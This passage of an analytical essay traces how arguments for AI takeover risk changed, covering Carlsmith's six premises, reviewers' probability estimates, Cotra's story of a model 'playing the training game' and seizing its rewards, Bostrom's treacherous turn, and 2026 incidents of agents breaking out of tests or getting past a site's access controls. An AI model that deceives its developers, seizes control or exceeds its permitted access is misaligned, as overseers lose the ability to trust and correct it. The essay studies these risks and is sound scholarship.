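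Now a pandemic begins, and everyone knows the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. Other people want the chimpanzees' help to win an election, make a billion dollars or defeat an enemy, and those who refuse it fall behind those who accept it. The chimpanzees may have cooperated sincerely in the laboratory because they had no better option there, but they get other options as people use them in more places.

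Nobody in this story is stupid, and the chimpanzees don't have to deceive anyone. People may even know that the chimpanzees are dangerous and use them anyway, because the disease is killing their parents now and the danger seems remote. The story is a good answer to the idea that misaligned systems would be useless.

The story is weaker as evidence about real AI, because Carlsmith stipulates that the chimpanzees don't care about people. Premise 3 addresses whether trained systems will be like that. Drexler's view also suggests a safer way to use the chimpanzees: they could send out a vaccine design for people to test in clinical trials, without controlling the factory or the health service. That would work well for a vaccine, but less well for a military strategy, which nobody can test before the war.

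Finally, a system may behave well to get itself deployed, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Carlsmith thought it might even appeal to people's moral concern about how they treat AI, whether or not that concern was justified. Like Shah, he expected developers to catch crude lies from weaker systems, but he added that a system much cleverer than its developers might still fool them.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on AI systems deceiving people. He called deception a fairly specific behaviour, since it requires a system to care about the future, have enough to gain from deployment and avoid getting caught. Premise 3 can still be true if no AI ever deceives anyone, because a system that behaved well in testing can later encounter an opportunity that never arose in testing.

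### Racing as an assumption

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, dealt with the human decisions differently. Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, had noticed that discussions of how likely an AI takeover was often turned into arguments about whether people would build such powerful systems or how they would respond to warning signs. She deliberately set those questions aside and stated her answers as assumptions:

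- *Racing forward*: AI companies try to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before the models could defeat all of humanity.
- *Scaling*: companies can get models that powerful by training them on many difficult tasks, with people judging the results, and need only larger models and harder tasks to go further.
- *Naive safety effort*: companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday use, but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

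Cotra argued that if all three assumptions hold, a takeover is more likely than not. She found the scaling assumption plausible enough to examine. She said she made the other two to find out what would happen without special precautions, not because she believed them. Her conclusion is conditional on these assumptions, so it can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5 per cent. An overall estimate would also need the probability that the assumptions hold. To take invented figures, if that probability is 20 per cent and takeover has a 60 per cent chance when they hold, they contribute 12 percentage points to the total risk.

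She made her case through a story about a company called Magma, which trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. People reward Alex for good work and penalise it for lying or causing harm. Whenever they find a fault, they change the training until the fault disappears from their tests. By the end, Alex passes every safety test they can devise.

But the people who judge Alex sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that in 95 of 100 tasks the honest answer gets the best rating, and in the other five the judges prefer something false. Training then favours a model that gives whatever answer it predicts the judges will prefer, because it does well in all 100 tasks, while a model that is always honest does well in only 95. Cotra called this "playing the training game". Alex can play it well because it understands how its training works and how its judges think.

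Magma then uses many copies of Alex to speed up research. The copies soon change the world faster than people can follow, and people can no longer check what the copies are doing. Until then, the best way for Alex to earn rewards was mostly to do what people wanted. Now it can do better by taking control of the rewards and stopping anyone from taking them back. If Alex wants something other than rewards, taking control helps it get that too.

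Cotra said the details of the story were unlikely. She expected slower progress, more specialised models and no clear line between training one system and deploying another, but she thought the basic argument would still hold.

Cotra assumed that Magma would deploy Alex, but she also gave a reason why a real company might deploy such a model. A model that insults its users or deletes a customer's code is hard to sell, so companies will fix those faults. Cotra thought ordinary human feedback could fix them well enough to make a model commercially viable without reducing the risk of takeover. This is a serious problem for Garfinkel's argument, because companies would then profit from the very safety work that makes a dangerous system attractive to deploy.

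She was also less hopeful than many safety researchers, who expected companies to slow down when their systems became dangerous. She thought that somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would try to race ahead and that everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first. If companies raced, she feared that their safety efforts might also be naive. She thought the world might still coordinate if people agreed about the danger, but in 2022 many researchers and executives didn't seem to think a takeover was likely even in her scenario.

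By 2026 the third assumption no longer described the leading companies well. Anthropic was studying how its own training could produce models that break out of tests, and senior staff openly discussed human extinction. The racing assumption had held up better, since OpenAI trained a more powerful model even after employees of the leading laboratories had asked for ways to slow down. But Cotra's version also requires companies to keep going until their models could defeat humanity, and they could still stop before then.

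## What did reviewers still dispute in the revised argument?

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probability for each of its six premises. Twelve reviewers let the foundation publish their reviews. These twelve included several philosophers, people who worked on AI safety or forecasting, an academic computer scientist and a software engineer on an AI research team.

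A reviewer who doubted that people would want such systems at all could give a low number for incentives, Carlsmith's second premise. One who thought that unsafe systems would be too obviously bad to use could give a low number for alignment difficulty, his third. (That premise compares safe systems with unsafe ones that still look worth deploying.) The reviewers gave these figures:

| Reviewer | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Catastrophe by 2070 |
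|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | – | 95% (shorter version) | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 65% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 50% | 70% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith himself* | 80% | 40% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 80% | 50% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 80% | 30% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 50% | 80% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 80% | 40% | 0.5% |
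| Ben Garfinkel | 80% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | 50% | – | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 20% | 0.1% | 0.00002% |

A dash means the reviewer gave no figure. Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), responded to a three-premise version of the argument, in which no premise was about incentives alone.

The reviewers' highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3 per cent, a little below Carlsmith's own estimate. But Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so the median isn't strong evidence, and the reviewers' reasons are more useful.

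### Which premises changed the total

Eleven reviewers estimated the probability of the incentives premise, and their median was 80 per cent, the same as Carlsmith's estimate. Only Thorstad went below 50. The ten estimates for alignment difficulty ranged from 0.1 to 80 per cent. The median reviewer found this premise more plausible than Carlsmith did, at about 58 per cent compared with his 40.

Putting one reviewer's number at a time into Carlsmith's calculation, and leaving his other five alone, shows how much each disagreement matters:

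| Changed premise | Carlsmith's figure | Reviewer's figure | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives (Nanda) | 80% | 50% | 3.2% |
| Incentives (Thorstad) | 80% | 20% | 1.3% |
| Alignment difficulty (Garfinkel) | 40% | 15% | 1.9% |
| Alignment difficulty (Kokotajlo) | 40% | 75% | 9.6% |
| Alignment difficulty (Thorstad) | 40% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage (anonymous engineer) | 65% | 10% | 0.8% |
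| Humanity loses power (Kokotajlo) | 40% | 95% | 12% |

Thorstad was the only reviewer whose view of incentives would cut Carlsmith's overall risk estimate by half or more. He wanted a clearer account of agentic planning and a positive argument for instrumental convergence, a complaint he later developed in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on incentives, on alignment difficulty and on the chance of a trillion dollars of damage, but his overall risk estimate was only a tenth of Carlsmith's. He expected APS systems to arrive later, and he thought people could correct a failure fairly easily unless capability jumped or many systems had long been colluding to deceive them. He also doubted that a world run by slightly misaligned systems would be a catastrophe.

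Most reviewers accepted the incentive premise, but this does not show that they accepted the deployment premise, because Carlsmith had spread that claim over several steps. The anonymous engineer gave alignment difficulty a probability of 80 per cent, the highest figure of the ten, but thought that warning shots would probably teach people enough to prevent a trillion-dollar failure. This objection is about what people will do, and it affected the total more than Nanda's doubts about incentives did.

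### Why Garfinkel still disagreed

Garfinkel had argued for years that badly aligned systems wouldn't be worth deploying, so his review is the best test of whether Carlsmith had answered that objection. In his replies to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he largely agreed with Carlsmith's discussion of deployment. Carlsmith's reasons why people might use systems they knew to be misaligned changed Garfinkel's views more than anything else in the report, and he thought the story about the clever chimpanzees had moved him a bit.

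He still put the probability that alignment would be difficult at only 15 per cent, and called this the most important point of disagreement. He now doubted that ordinary training would produce systems that seek power.

Garfinkel thought it was an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like a plane that crashes or a pair of pants that explodes. Anybody could make exploding pants by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making pants leads to an explosion by accident. A badly designed plane, however, tends to crash even though nobody intended it to.

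Garfinkel also gave an example of how a system could be misaligned without having any tendency to seize power. In the example, people train a system by rating its behaviour. They penalise anything close to violence in many different situations. They also penalise walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT", but the training building has only one such door. In a new building, the system remains completely non-violent but walks through other fire exits, which its makers didn't want. Garfinkel saw no reason why this kind of misalignment should be rare.

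He also pointed out that a helpful personal assistant is very different from a system able to take over the world. If training gradually turned one into the other, the system would at some stage make clumsy threats and failed attempts to take over, and the people giving feedback would have to keep rewarding this behavior.

Carlsmith accepted much of this. He wrote that training a system specifically not to seek power, even if its other goals were imperfect, was one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that people would reward good behaviour that came from bad motives, though not that they would reward visibly terrible behaviour. A system that plans can work out how to take power without having practised it, just as a person can plan a first burglary. He also feared that a system trained not to kill its overseer might do the nearest thing that nobody had penalised, such as freezing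 him.

Garfinkel agreed that planning makes the danger more plausible, because a system that plans could make its clumsy early attempts internally, where no human would see them. He remained unsure how much difference this made and wanted a better analysis.

In his reply, Carlsmith explains how good behaviour in training could hide a desire for power, but he doesn't show how often training would produce such a desire. He and the reviewer gave this premise different probabilities largely because their guesses about that frequency differed. By this point, they mostly agreed about the people who would release the system.

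Two other reviewers raised something close to Garfinkel's older idea of entanglement. Wallace, a philosopher of physics, suspected that nobody would learn how to make APS systems without also learning a lot about their goals. The anonymous engineer thought that developers might need better control over a system's decisions before they could make it more capable. If they are right, alignment work will partly keep pace with capability for commercial reasons. But people who share this idea can still differ widely in their confidence, as these two did when they put alignment difficulty at 30 and 80 per cent.

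### Objections to the account of deployment

Several reviewers accepted that unsafe deployment was possible but thought Carlsmith had described it badly. Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought Carlsmith focused too much on rational people weighing costs and benefits and too little on bias.

Carlsmith had allowed for mistaken beliefs, but bias pushes developers' mistakes in the same direction. In the earlier release example, the owner gains on average by releasing a system if its chance of failure is below about 9 per cent. Suppose the true chance is 15 per cent. If developers make random errors, some will guess too low and others too high, and a second opinion will often help. But if years of work on a project lead everyone in the industry to halve their estimates, they will all put the chance at 7.5 per cent and release their systems. A second opinion wouldn't help then, because the second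 developer would be just as hopeful as the first.

This objection suggests that a model of careful decision makers underestimates the risk. But bias can also make people too cautious, since they often fear a new technology more than the evidence justifies, as Pinker complained about nuclear power.

Lifland, a forecaster, pointed out that the premises cover only unsafe systems that look attractive to deploy, but somebody might deploy an unattractive one. Soares made the same point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, though he mostly had in mind systems that get out without anyone intending it. Carlsmith replied there that people might also deploy a system out of scientific curiosity. The break-outs of 2026 show that systems can get out unintentionally, though only on a small scale. Lifland put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent through the six premises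 and at 35 to 40 per cent from AI of any kind. The second figure includes other dangers besides unattractive systems, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the size of this gap.

Lifland also thought the whole report wrongly encouraged readers to picture just one or a few systems when asking whether a deployed system will overpower humanity. He argued that, to be safe, humanity has to reach a state in which *nobody* deploys such a system, and stay there. He compared this with a board game, where a good player thinks about which positions lead to a win and not just about how to avoid losing on the next turn. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a really good future would bring in too many other questions, but he agreed that a state where nobody deploys such systems is important and that he could have emphasised it more.

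The anonymous engineer was optimistic because few organisations will be able to build an APS system. Carlsmith had compared unsafe AI to carbon emissions, but almost anybody can emit carbon. The fifty owners in the earlier example had a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure, while five would have only about a 10 per cent chance. Regulators can also watch five companies much more closely than fifty, and each company has a larger share in any disaster and so a stronger reason to prevent it.

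The engineer's objection is good as long as only a few organisations can build these systems. It weakens if costs fall or if somebody steals or publishes a finished system. Even a few developers can also sell the same faulty system to millions of customers, so far more people decide whether to deploy it than whether to build it.

Levinstein, a philosopher, wanted more attention to the possibility that people would give AI systems power voluntarily. Christiano and Critch had described something like this, but the scenario fits awkwardly into Carlsmith's argument, which measures failure partly by the damage that systems do. Garfinkel also had trouble with this measure, because he couldn't tell what a trillion dollars of damage should look like. He would have preferred to estimate the loss of human control directly. Carlsmith granted that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging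 anything.

### Would a trillion-dollar failure change anything?

Soares disagreed with Carlsmith most sharply about what happens after a dangerous system is deployed. He doubted that the world would see many failures large enough to cost a trillion dollars but too small to kill everyone. He thought a system's abilities can change abruptly as its thinking improves, so developers might spend only a weekend in the range where such failures occur.

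He didn't expect a warning of that size to help much anyway. He called the coronavirus a 10 trillion dollar warning shot about pandemics, but was sure governments still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that if society can't ban research with dubious benefits and only a handful of academics to defend it, it won't restrain AI, which has huge benefits and very rich companies behind it.

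Carlsmith found the example of the pandemic fairly compelling, but he pointed out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island did far less damage and still changed what people were willing to build. He also imagined a rogue AI system that killed 50 million people before governments stopped it by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He could easily picture research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought a system was very unlikely to be capable of doing that much damage and no more.

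Nothing in 2026 tested this directly, because the incidents caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. But they are relevant to a related claim by Carlsmith. He expected developers to release systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and take some powers back. He thought it misleading to imagine a "big red deploy button" that somebody presses with almost no idea of what will follow. The companies did roughly what he expected when they cut off their models' access to the live internet, though only after some of the models had misused it.

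### Does multiplying six numbers understate the risk?

Soares also objected to the form of the argument. A person who wants to seem reasonable will avoid extreme probabilities and give most claims something near 50 per cent. Multiplying *n* such probabilities gives a total near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three claims give 12.5 per cent and six give about 1.6 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between these, and Soares worried that it reflected the method more than the evidence. People who share this worry call the mistake the *multi-stage fallacy*.

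He tested the effect on his own estimates. For three premises he gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. When he quickly chose numbers for six premises, he got 69 per cent, although his beliefs hadn't changed. Kokotajlo, who thought there was an even chance of APS systems by 2030, apparently adjusted for the same problem. His six numbers multiply to about 44 per cent, but he put the overall risk at 65 per cent. Garfinkel later said he was surprised that his own answers implied 0.4 per cent, because he would have predicted closer to 2 per cent.

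Multiplying the probabilities of the premises works if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. People go wrong when they forget how much the earlier premises should change the later probabilities. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of three bad events has a 90 per cent chance of happening in a careless world and a 10 per cent chance in a careful one. Before anything happens, each event has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5 per cent. But if the first event happens, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82 per cent. If the second happens too, the chance of the third rises to 89 per cent. The chance of all three is therefore 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36 per cent, nearly three times as high.

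Human decisions may well create this kind of hidden link, since a society careless enough to deploy a dangerous system is probably also bad at stopping it. Carlsmith had been thinking of raising the probability of his fifth premise, that the loss of power spreads to nearly all of humanity, for a related reason. Worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may also tend to be worlds where it takes over completely. But he saw no obvious link between how hard alignment is and how well governments respond, so this reasoning doesn't justify raising the probability of every premise.

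He also denied that a long list of premises is always a trick. Some claims do have several parts whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the argument for AI catastrophe also had at least two or three parts: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

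Soares answered that survival also requires several conditions to hold. For illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. If these have moderate probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that people could survive without meeting all three conditions. For example, mediocre researchers might still solve an easy problem.

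Both men were right about the other's example, because listing everything an outcome requires tends to make it look unlikely, whether the outcome is disaster or survival. The objection is a good reason to distrust an estimate of 0.4 per cent that came from six moderate guesses, but it can't show that the true figure is 77 per cent. To support that figure, Soares needed his beliefs about sudden jumps in capability and incompetent institutions, which he would have to defend however many premises the argument had.

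The dispute influenced a later survey. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to give a very similar survey to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The new survey included a question about the multi-stage fallacy.

### Would buyers prefer a milder system?

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers accepted that people would have strong reasons to build agents. Grace (2022), who argued a few months later for slowing AI down, asked in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* how strongly those agents would pursue their goals. She set out what she saw as the basic argument for catastrophe and listed more than a dozen gaps in it, including one about what customers would want to buy.

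She began with a *utility maximiser*, a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. Such a system would have an interest in controlling nearly everything. A thermostat of this kind, set to 68 degrees, might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a vast mining empire to keep the room at that temperature.

No real system can do all the calculation that maximising utility would require. Grace used the term *pseudo-agent* for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximiser, which includes people. She thought many useful systems could be much weaker pseudo-agents than people are. For example, a machine might tidy a house by following an enormous number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house in familiar conditions, but it would never look for a strange new way to do so.

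Customers want systems that pursue goals to some degree, because this saves them from working out every step themselves. But if a strong maximiser with a slightly wrong goal causes disasters, a somewhat weaker one will presumably cause smaller problems for its owner. Grace therefore expected customers to choose a system that does much of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits. She noted that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who try to help the company in unforeseen ways.

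This is a better argument than "nobody would build it", because it leaves room for people to build agents and offers an ordinary reason for them not to build the most dangerous kind. Grace conceded that buyers would still choose more agency than is good for society, since some of the side effects fall on other people.

A small calculation shows how that could become a problem. Let *a* measure how strongly a system pursues its goal, from 0 for a simple tool to 1 for something close to a maximiser. Suppose the buyer gains 10*a* in useful work and loses 8*a*² through side effects, while other people lose 4*a*². The best level is *a* = 0.625 for the buyer and about 0.42 for society as a whole. If developers then halve the harm to the buyer but not the harm to others, the buyer will want the strongest system available, at *a* = 1, though the best level for society will have risen only to 0.625.

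The figures are made up, but the pattern is the one Cotra worried about, with each commercial fix making a stronger agent more attractive.

Grace added that AI agents are at a disadvantage as employees because nobody can be sure what their goals are. Even a perfectly aligned system is less valuable if its owner can't verify that it is aligned. The owner might do nearly as well with a person who uses AI tools, especially for large decisions, where the extra time is worth taking. Someone choosing a mortgage, for example, can find a calculator instead of relying on quick mental arithmetic.

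Her other counterarguments were less about buyers. For instance, she suggested that the same reasoning would "prove" that corporations will destroy the world, since they also pursue goals that differ from most people's and are more capable than any individual. She concluded that catastrophe was a reasonable concern but didn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that the danger depends less on what kind of agent people buy than on how hard a job they give it. They called a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whether or not it maximises anything. A system that maximises nothing can still drive a car from one place to another. But a system that does a job nobody has ever managed must, almost by definition, find a new way to do it. Many new ways of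 achieving very difficult objectives involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

They expected people to keep setting harder objectives, either because the goals are hard in themselves, such as preventing all diseases, or because competition makes them harder. A party might win one election with an AI system that is very good at placing advertisements, but next time the other party has one too, so winning requires something stronger. They also replied that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity, because it consists of a fairly small number of people who don't work together perfectly.

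Jenner and Treutlein agreed with Grace that people probably won't build systems they *know* will lead to bad outcomes. They feared that people would recognize the danger too late, either because the world got worse in ways nobody noticed or because safety methods worked up to some level of capability and then suddenly failed. They admitted that their belief that the hardest objectives lead to dangerous plans rested on "fuzzy intuitions". A commenter objected that people might become harder to overpower as AI improved, with help from other AI systems, and one of the two conceded that their reply hadn't dealt with this well.

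Their response shows that Grace's argument depends on buyers having a milder system that does the job, but it doesn't refute her. If a stronger system is the only way to win the election or keep up with a competitor, the buyer has to weigh its side effects against the consequences of losing, as in the races described earlier.

Developers now sell agents in large numbers, which partly tests Grace's argument. She imagined one future in which most customers want systems that turn an input into an output without pursuing a goal, and that hasn't lasted. She also imagined one in which AI systems work hard at limited jobs without aiming to run the world, which fits the products on sale much better. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but considered the larger problem unsolved.

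But the agent that got past a government website's access controls for hospital data was doing a limited job too. It found a new and unwelcome way to reach an ordinary objective, as Jenner and Treutlein predicted agents would with much harder objectives. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, so commercial pressure does favour tamer agents once people notice the damage. But that pressure hasn't led companies to sell weaker agents, and no customer has yet had to choose between a mild agent and one that could do something as difficult as preventing all diseases.

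## Did the objections change the argument or only its wording?

By 2022, the argument that Carlsmith's reviewers and Grace were criticising looked quite different from the one in *Superintelligence*. It included premises about what companies and governments would do, and it no longer needed a sudden jump in capability. The critics may have forced these changes, or the argument may have stayed the same and only its emphasis changed. Researchers were already debating this in 2019, two years before Carlsmith's report.

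### Several arguments or one?

In early 2019 Richard Ngo, then a newcomer to the field, attended a conference on beneficial AI and noticed how varied people's reasons for worrying were. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) lists six:

1. A superintelligent system will maximise some fixed measure, and nobody can write down a measure that captures everything people value.
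2. Even if people knew exactly what they wanted, they don't know how to build a system that tries to do it.
3. AI systems will come to run the economy, and any company or country that slows down to align its systems will fall behind.
4. No human being could safely hold absolute power for long, so an AI that faithfully carries out one person's values isn't safe either.
5. People may use AI to invent weapons, attack infrastructure or run a permanent dictatorship.
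6. AI will change the world so much that it is worth trying to influence how.

Ngo credited the first argument to Yudkowsky and Bostrom and thought most of the others grew out of it. Only the third argument explains why careful people might release a system they hadn't managed to align. Ngo also asked for more descriptions of how people would come to deploy dangerous systems, which is much of what Carlsmith later provided.

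In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) found three features in the argument of *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from the alignment problem, capability jumps suddenly, and catastrophe is likely. Much of the rest of the argument, including the treacherous turn, depends on the sudden jump, because without it people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump but still worried about alignment. Other writers had also moved away from alignment and worried instead about misuse or war between great powers.

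Adamczewski thought the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and didn't explain why people couldn't fix misaligned systems while those systems were still weak. He said many of his ideas came from Garfinkel, so their criticisms aren't independent.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions since the early days, disagreed in the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. He thought many of the six arguments had been there from the start, but people hadn't written them up clearly or had stopped emphasising them. Yudkowsky, for example, was already taking the danger in people's own values seriously when he proposed an AI that would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Early writers had also wanted a single AI in charge of the world. One reason was fear of a sudden jump, and another was that Dai and others thought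 competition among many powerful AIs might end badly whatever anybody did.

Carlsmith sided mostly with Dai. He saw a shift "in some places", but for him and many people he knew, the basic idea was still that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and, if their objectives were bad, might have reason to disempower people. Ngo later moved in this direction, adding a note that his first three arguments and the stronger version of his sixth were parts of one "second species" argument. According to that argument, people control the world because they are its most intelligent species, so they should expect to lose that control to something much more intelligent unless they find a reliable way to prevent it.

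This disagreement is partly about what counts as the argument. Carlsmith's basic idea is about what powerful agents might do, and it is much the same in Yudkowsky's chapter, Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's own report. But it doesn't cover whether anybody will deploy such agents or how likely a catastrophe is. Adamczewski compared complete arguments, from assumptions to conclusions, and those had changed.

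### Why it matters if the reasons change

Ngo was uneasy because people still concluded that AI safety is a priority, though their reasons had changed. He called this a warning sign of motivated thinking, especially when a group considers the belief important. Changing the reasons but keeping the conclusion can suggest that people want to believe it and are looking for ways to justify it.

Lempel and colleagues note that by then the arguments had motivated millions of dollars of donations and many career changes. Garfinkel told them he would want the arguments "much more sussed out" before he felt comfortable urging people already doing other good work to switch to AI.

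But a conclusion can also remain true when some of the reasons for it turn out to be wrong. Ngo, who credited the idea to the researcher Beth Barnes, imagined people in the 1930s worrying about nuclear weapons before any existed. Some might have feared deliberate use, and others an accidental launch, a chain reaction far larger than expected, or political instability. If physicists had shown that such a chain reaction was impossible, the other three fears would have been just as reasonable as before.

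Ngo and Dai disagreed about how much a change of reasons should count against a field. Ngo thought such a change was weak evidence that the problem was less important. Dai answered that researchers studying a real danger would also sometimes revise their arguments, so only an unusual amount of revision should count.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers studying a real danger have a 60 per cent chance of changing their arguments this much within ten years, and researchers studying an imaginary danger have an 80 per cent chance. Someone who began by thinking the danger equally likely to be real or imaginary should, after seeing the change, put the chance that it is real at about 43 per cent. If the chance of change is 60 per cent for both groups, the change is not evidence either way. Ngo said he had found more change than he expected, and that this might lower his opinion of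 the original arguments slightly, from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

It also matters which reason is right, because different reasons favour different work. Someone who expects a sudden jump wants researchers to solve alignment beforehand, while someone who expects slow progress and careless companies may do more good by working on testing rules or liability law.

### A test for a forced revision

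Arguments get longer and clearer as people work on them, so a new premise doesn't prove that a critic had any effect. A stricter test is to say that an objection forced a revision only if three things are true:

1. Somebody added, dropped or narrowed a premise.
2. The earlier main statements, meaning Yudkowsky's chapter and the central chapters of *Superintelligence*, did not already include the change.
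3. The author who made the change credits the critic or answers the objection by name.

The test isn't perfect, because an author may take an idea from a critic without saying so, or name a critic just to be polite. But an objection that passes all three parts very probably changed the argument. Carlsmith's report suits the test best because he wrote out his premises and said whom he was answering.

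| Objection | Change in Carlsmith's version | New? | Critic named? | Forced revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would build it | Incentives to build and deploy became a premise | Yes, as a premise | Only in a general list | Partly |
| We would turn it off | Little, since resistance to shutdown was already in the argument | No | Most critics came later | No |
| Unsafe systems are useless | The alignment premise now covers only systems that look worth deploying | Yes | Yes, Garfinkel | Yes |
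| Warnings will come | No sudden jump assumed, and failure to correct became a premise | Yes | Yes, Garfinkel | Yes |
| Agents are not needed | Agency defined, and the incentive to build agents became a premise | Yes, as a premise | Yes, Drexler | Yes |

The first row is the hardest to judge. Carlsmith includes Pinker, and LeCun with his co-author Zador, in a footnote on the objections he means to address. But he discusses them individually only when he turns to their suggestion that people seek power because of how they evolved, and that machines wouldn't share this history. Pinker joked that women were already an advanced form of intelligence without the urge to conquer. Carlsmith answers the evolutionary argument at some length. His sections on incentives and deployment, which deal with why anybody would build or release a dangerous system, don't mention Pinker or LeCun. The two made that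 question famous, but other critics seem to have done more to shape the answer.

The off-switch objection fails the test because the work addressing it predates 2017. Yudkowsky ran his experiment with an AI in a box in 2002. Bales and colleagues trace the idea that many different goals would lead a system to resist shutdown to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro and a 2012 paper by Bostrom. The papers on corrigibility and the off-switch game followed in 2015 and 2016. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was still offering the off switch as a reassurance in 2016. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes him asking whether people wouldn't notice an AI causing their extinction and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

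Drexler's objection also had a precedent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later helped run Open Philanthropy, suggested building AI as a tool that gives advice and doesn't act. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed whether such a tool might end up making its own plans. But neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky made the demand for agents a premise that could be false. Carlsmith did, and he wrote his definition of agentic planning partly in reply to Drexler. Under this definition, a system can be an agent without having long-term goals, working on them continuously or maximising any fixed measure, and several simpler systems can together form an agent. The definition drops some of the assumptions Drexler objected to, and the premise about demand covers much of the rest of his objection.

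### What Carlsmith took from Garfinkel

Garfinkel is the critic whose influence is easiest to see, since Carlsmith names him in more than a dozen footnotes. Garfinkel supplied the example of the house-cleaning robot and, in an unpublished document, much of Carlsmith's list of reasons why an automated economy might not need agents. When Carlsmith describes the view that gradual progress would give people enough warning, he quotes Garfinkel's hope that people "won't plough ahead creating systems that keep failing", then gives his three reasons for doubting it.

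Garfinkel, the person best known for doubting that people would deploy dangerous AI, also helped with the replies. Carlsmith thanks him for emphasising that a developer can gain by releasing a risky system even when society loses. Garfinkel was one of three people who discussed with Carlsmith why somebody might knowingly risk death for a large enough prize. He also suggested the kind of example in which several specialised systems, none of them an agent, together run a company strategically. All three points make dangerous deployment more plausible.

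The revision was partly a joint effort by people who disagreed about the size of the risk. That makes rationalisation less likely, since somebody protecting a belief doesn't usually ask its best critic for help. More importantly, Carlsmith changed the conclusion. Bostrom's book had presented catastrophe as the likely result. Carlsmith first put its probability at 5 per cent, and his estimate would have been about 10 per cent if he had treated two of his premises as certain: that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems, and that some deployed systems will seek power and do great damage. He also added steps at which the argument could fail, whereas people trying to save a conclusion normally look for reasons that support it better.

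The practical conclusion survived, because a 5 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment is still a strong reason to work on AI safety. Carlsmith also worked for a foundation that was already paying for that work. Ngo's warning therefore still applies to some extent, though much more to the claim that the field deserves its money and people than to the estimate of the risk.

Some parts of the new version were older. When Carlsmith replies that more capable systems may hide their faults better, he refers readers to Bostrom's story of the sandbox tests. But the argument now depended more on that reply. Bostrom could also argue that a sudden jump would make early failures useless as a guide. Once Christiano, Grace and Carlsmith stopped assuming a jump, they needed another explanation of why people wouldn't correct the problem in time.

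### Did later writers keep the change?

If the deployment premise fixed a real gap, later versions of the argument should include it or explain why they don't need it.

Bales and colleagues, writing in 2024, organise the case for concern around four questions, the last of which is why anybody would develop and deploy systems that could cause a catastrophe. They point to denial of the evidence, competition and systems that deceive their developers, all of which Carlsmith had also discussed. They also respond to Pinker's point that people control what they build. They agree that causing a catastrophe would be bad for business, but reply that well-meaning companies and regulators may be unable to foresee a system's bad behaviour.

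Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reverse the argument by asking how humanity could survive powerful AI. In their original list, people survive if progress stalls, if they ban further development, if alignment succeeds, or if they can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The objections "nobody would build it" and "we would turn it off" become two possible ways to survive, each with its own chance of failing. They worry that a ban would give an economic lead to any country that refused to join, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it.

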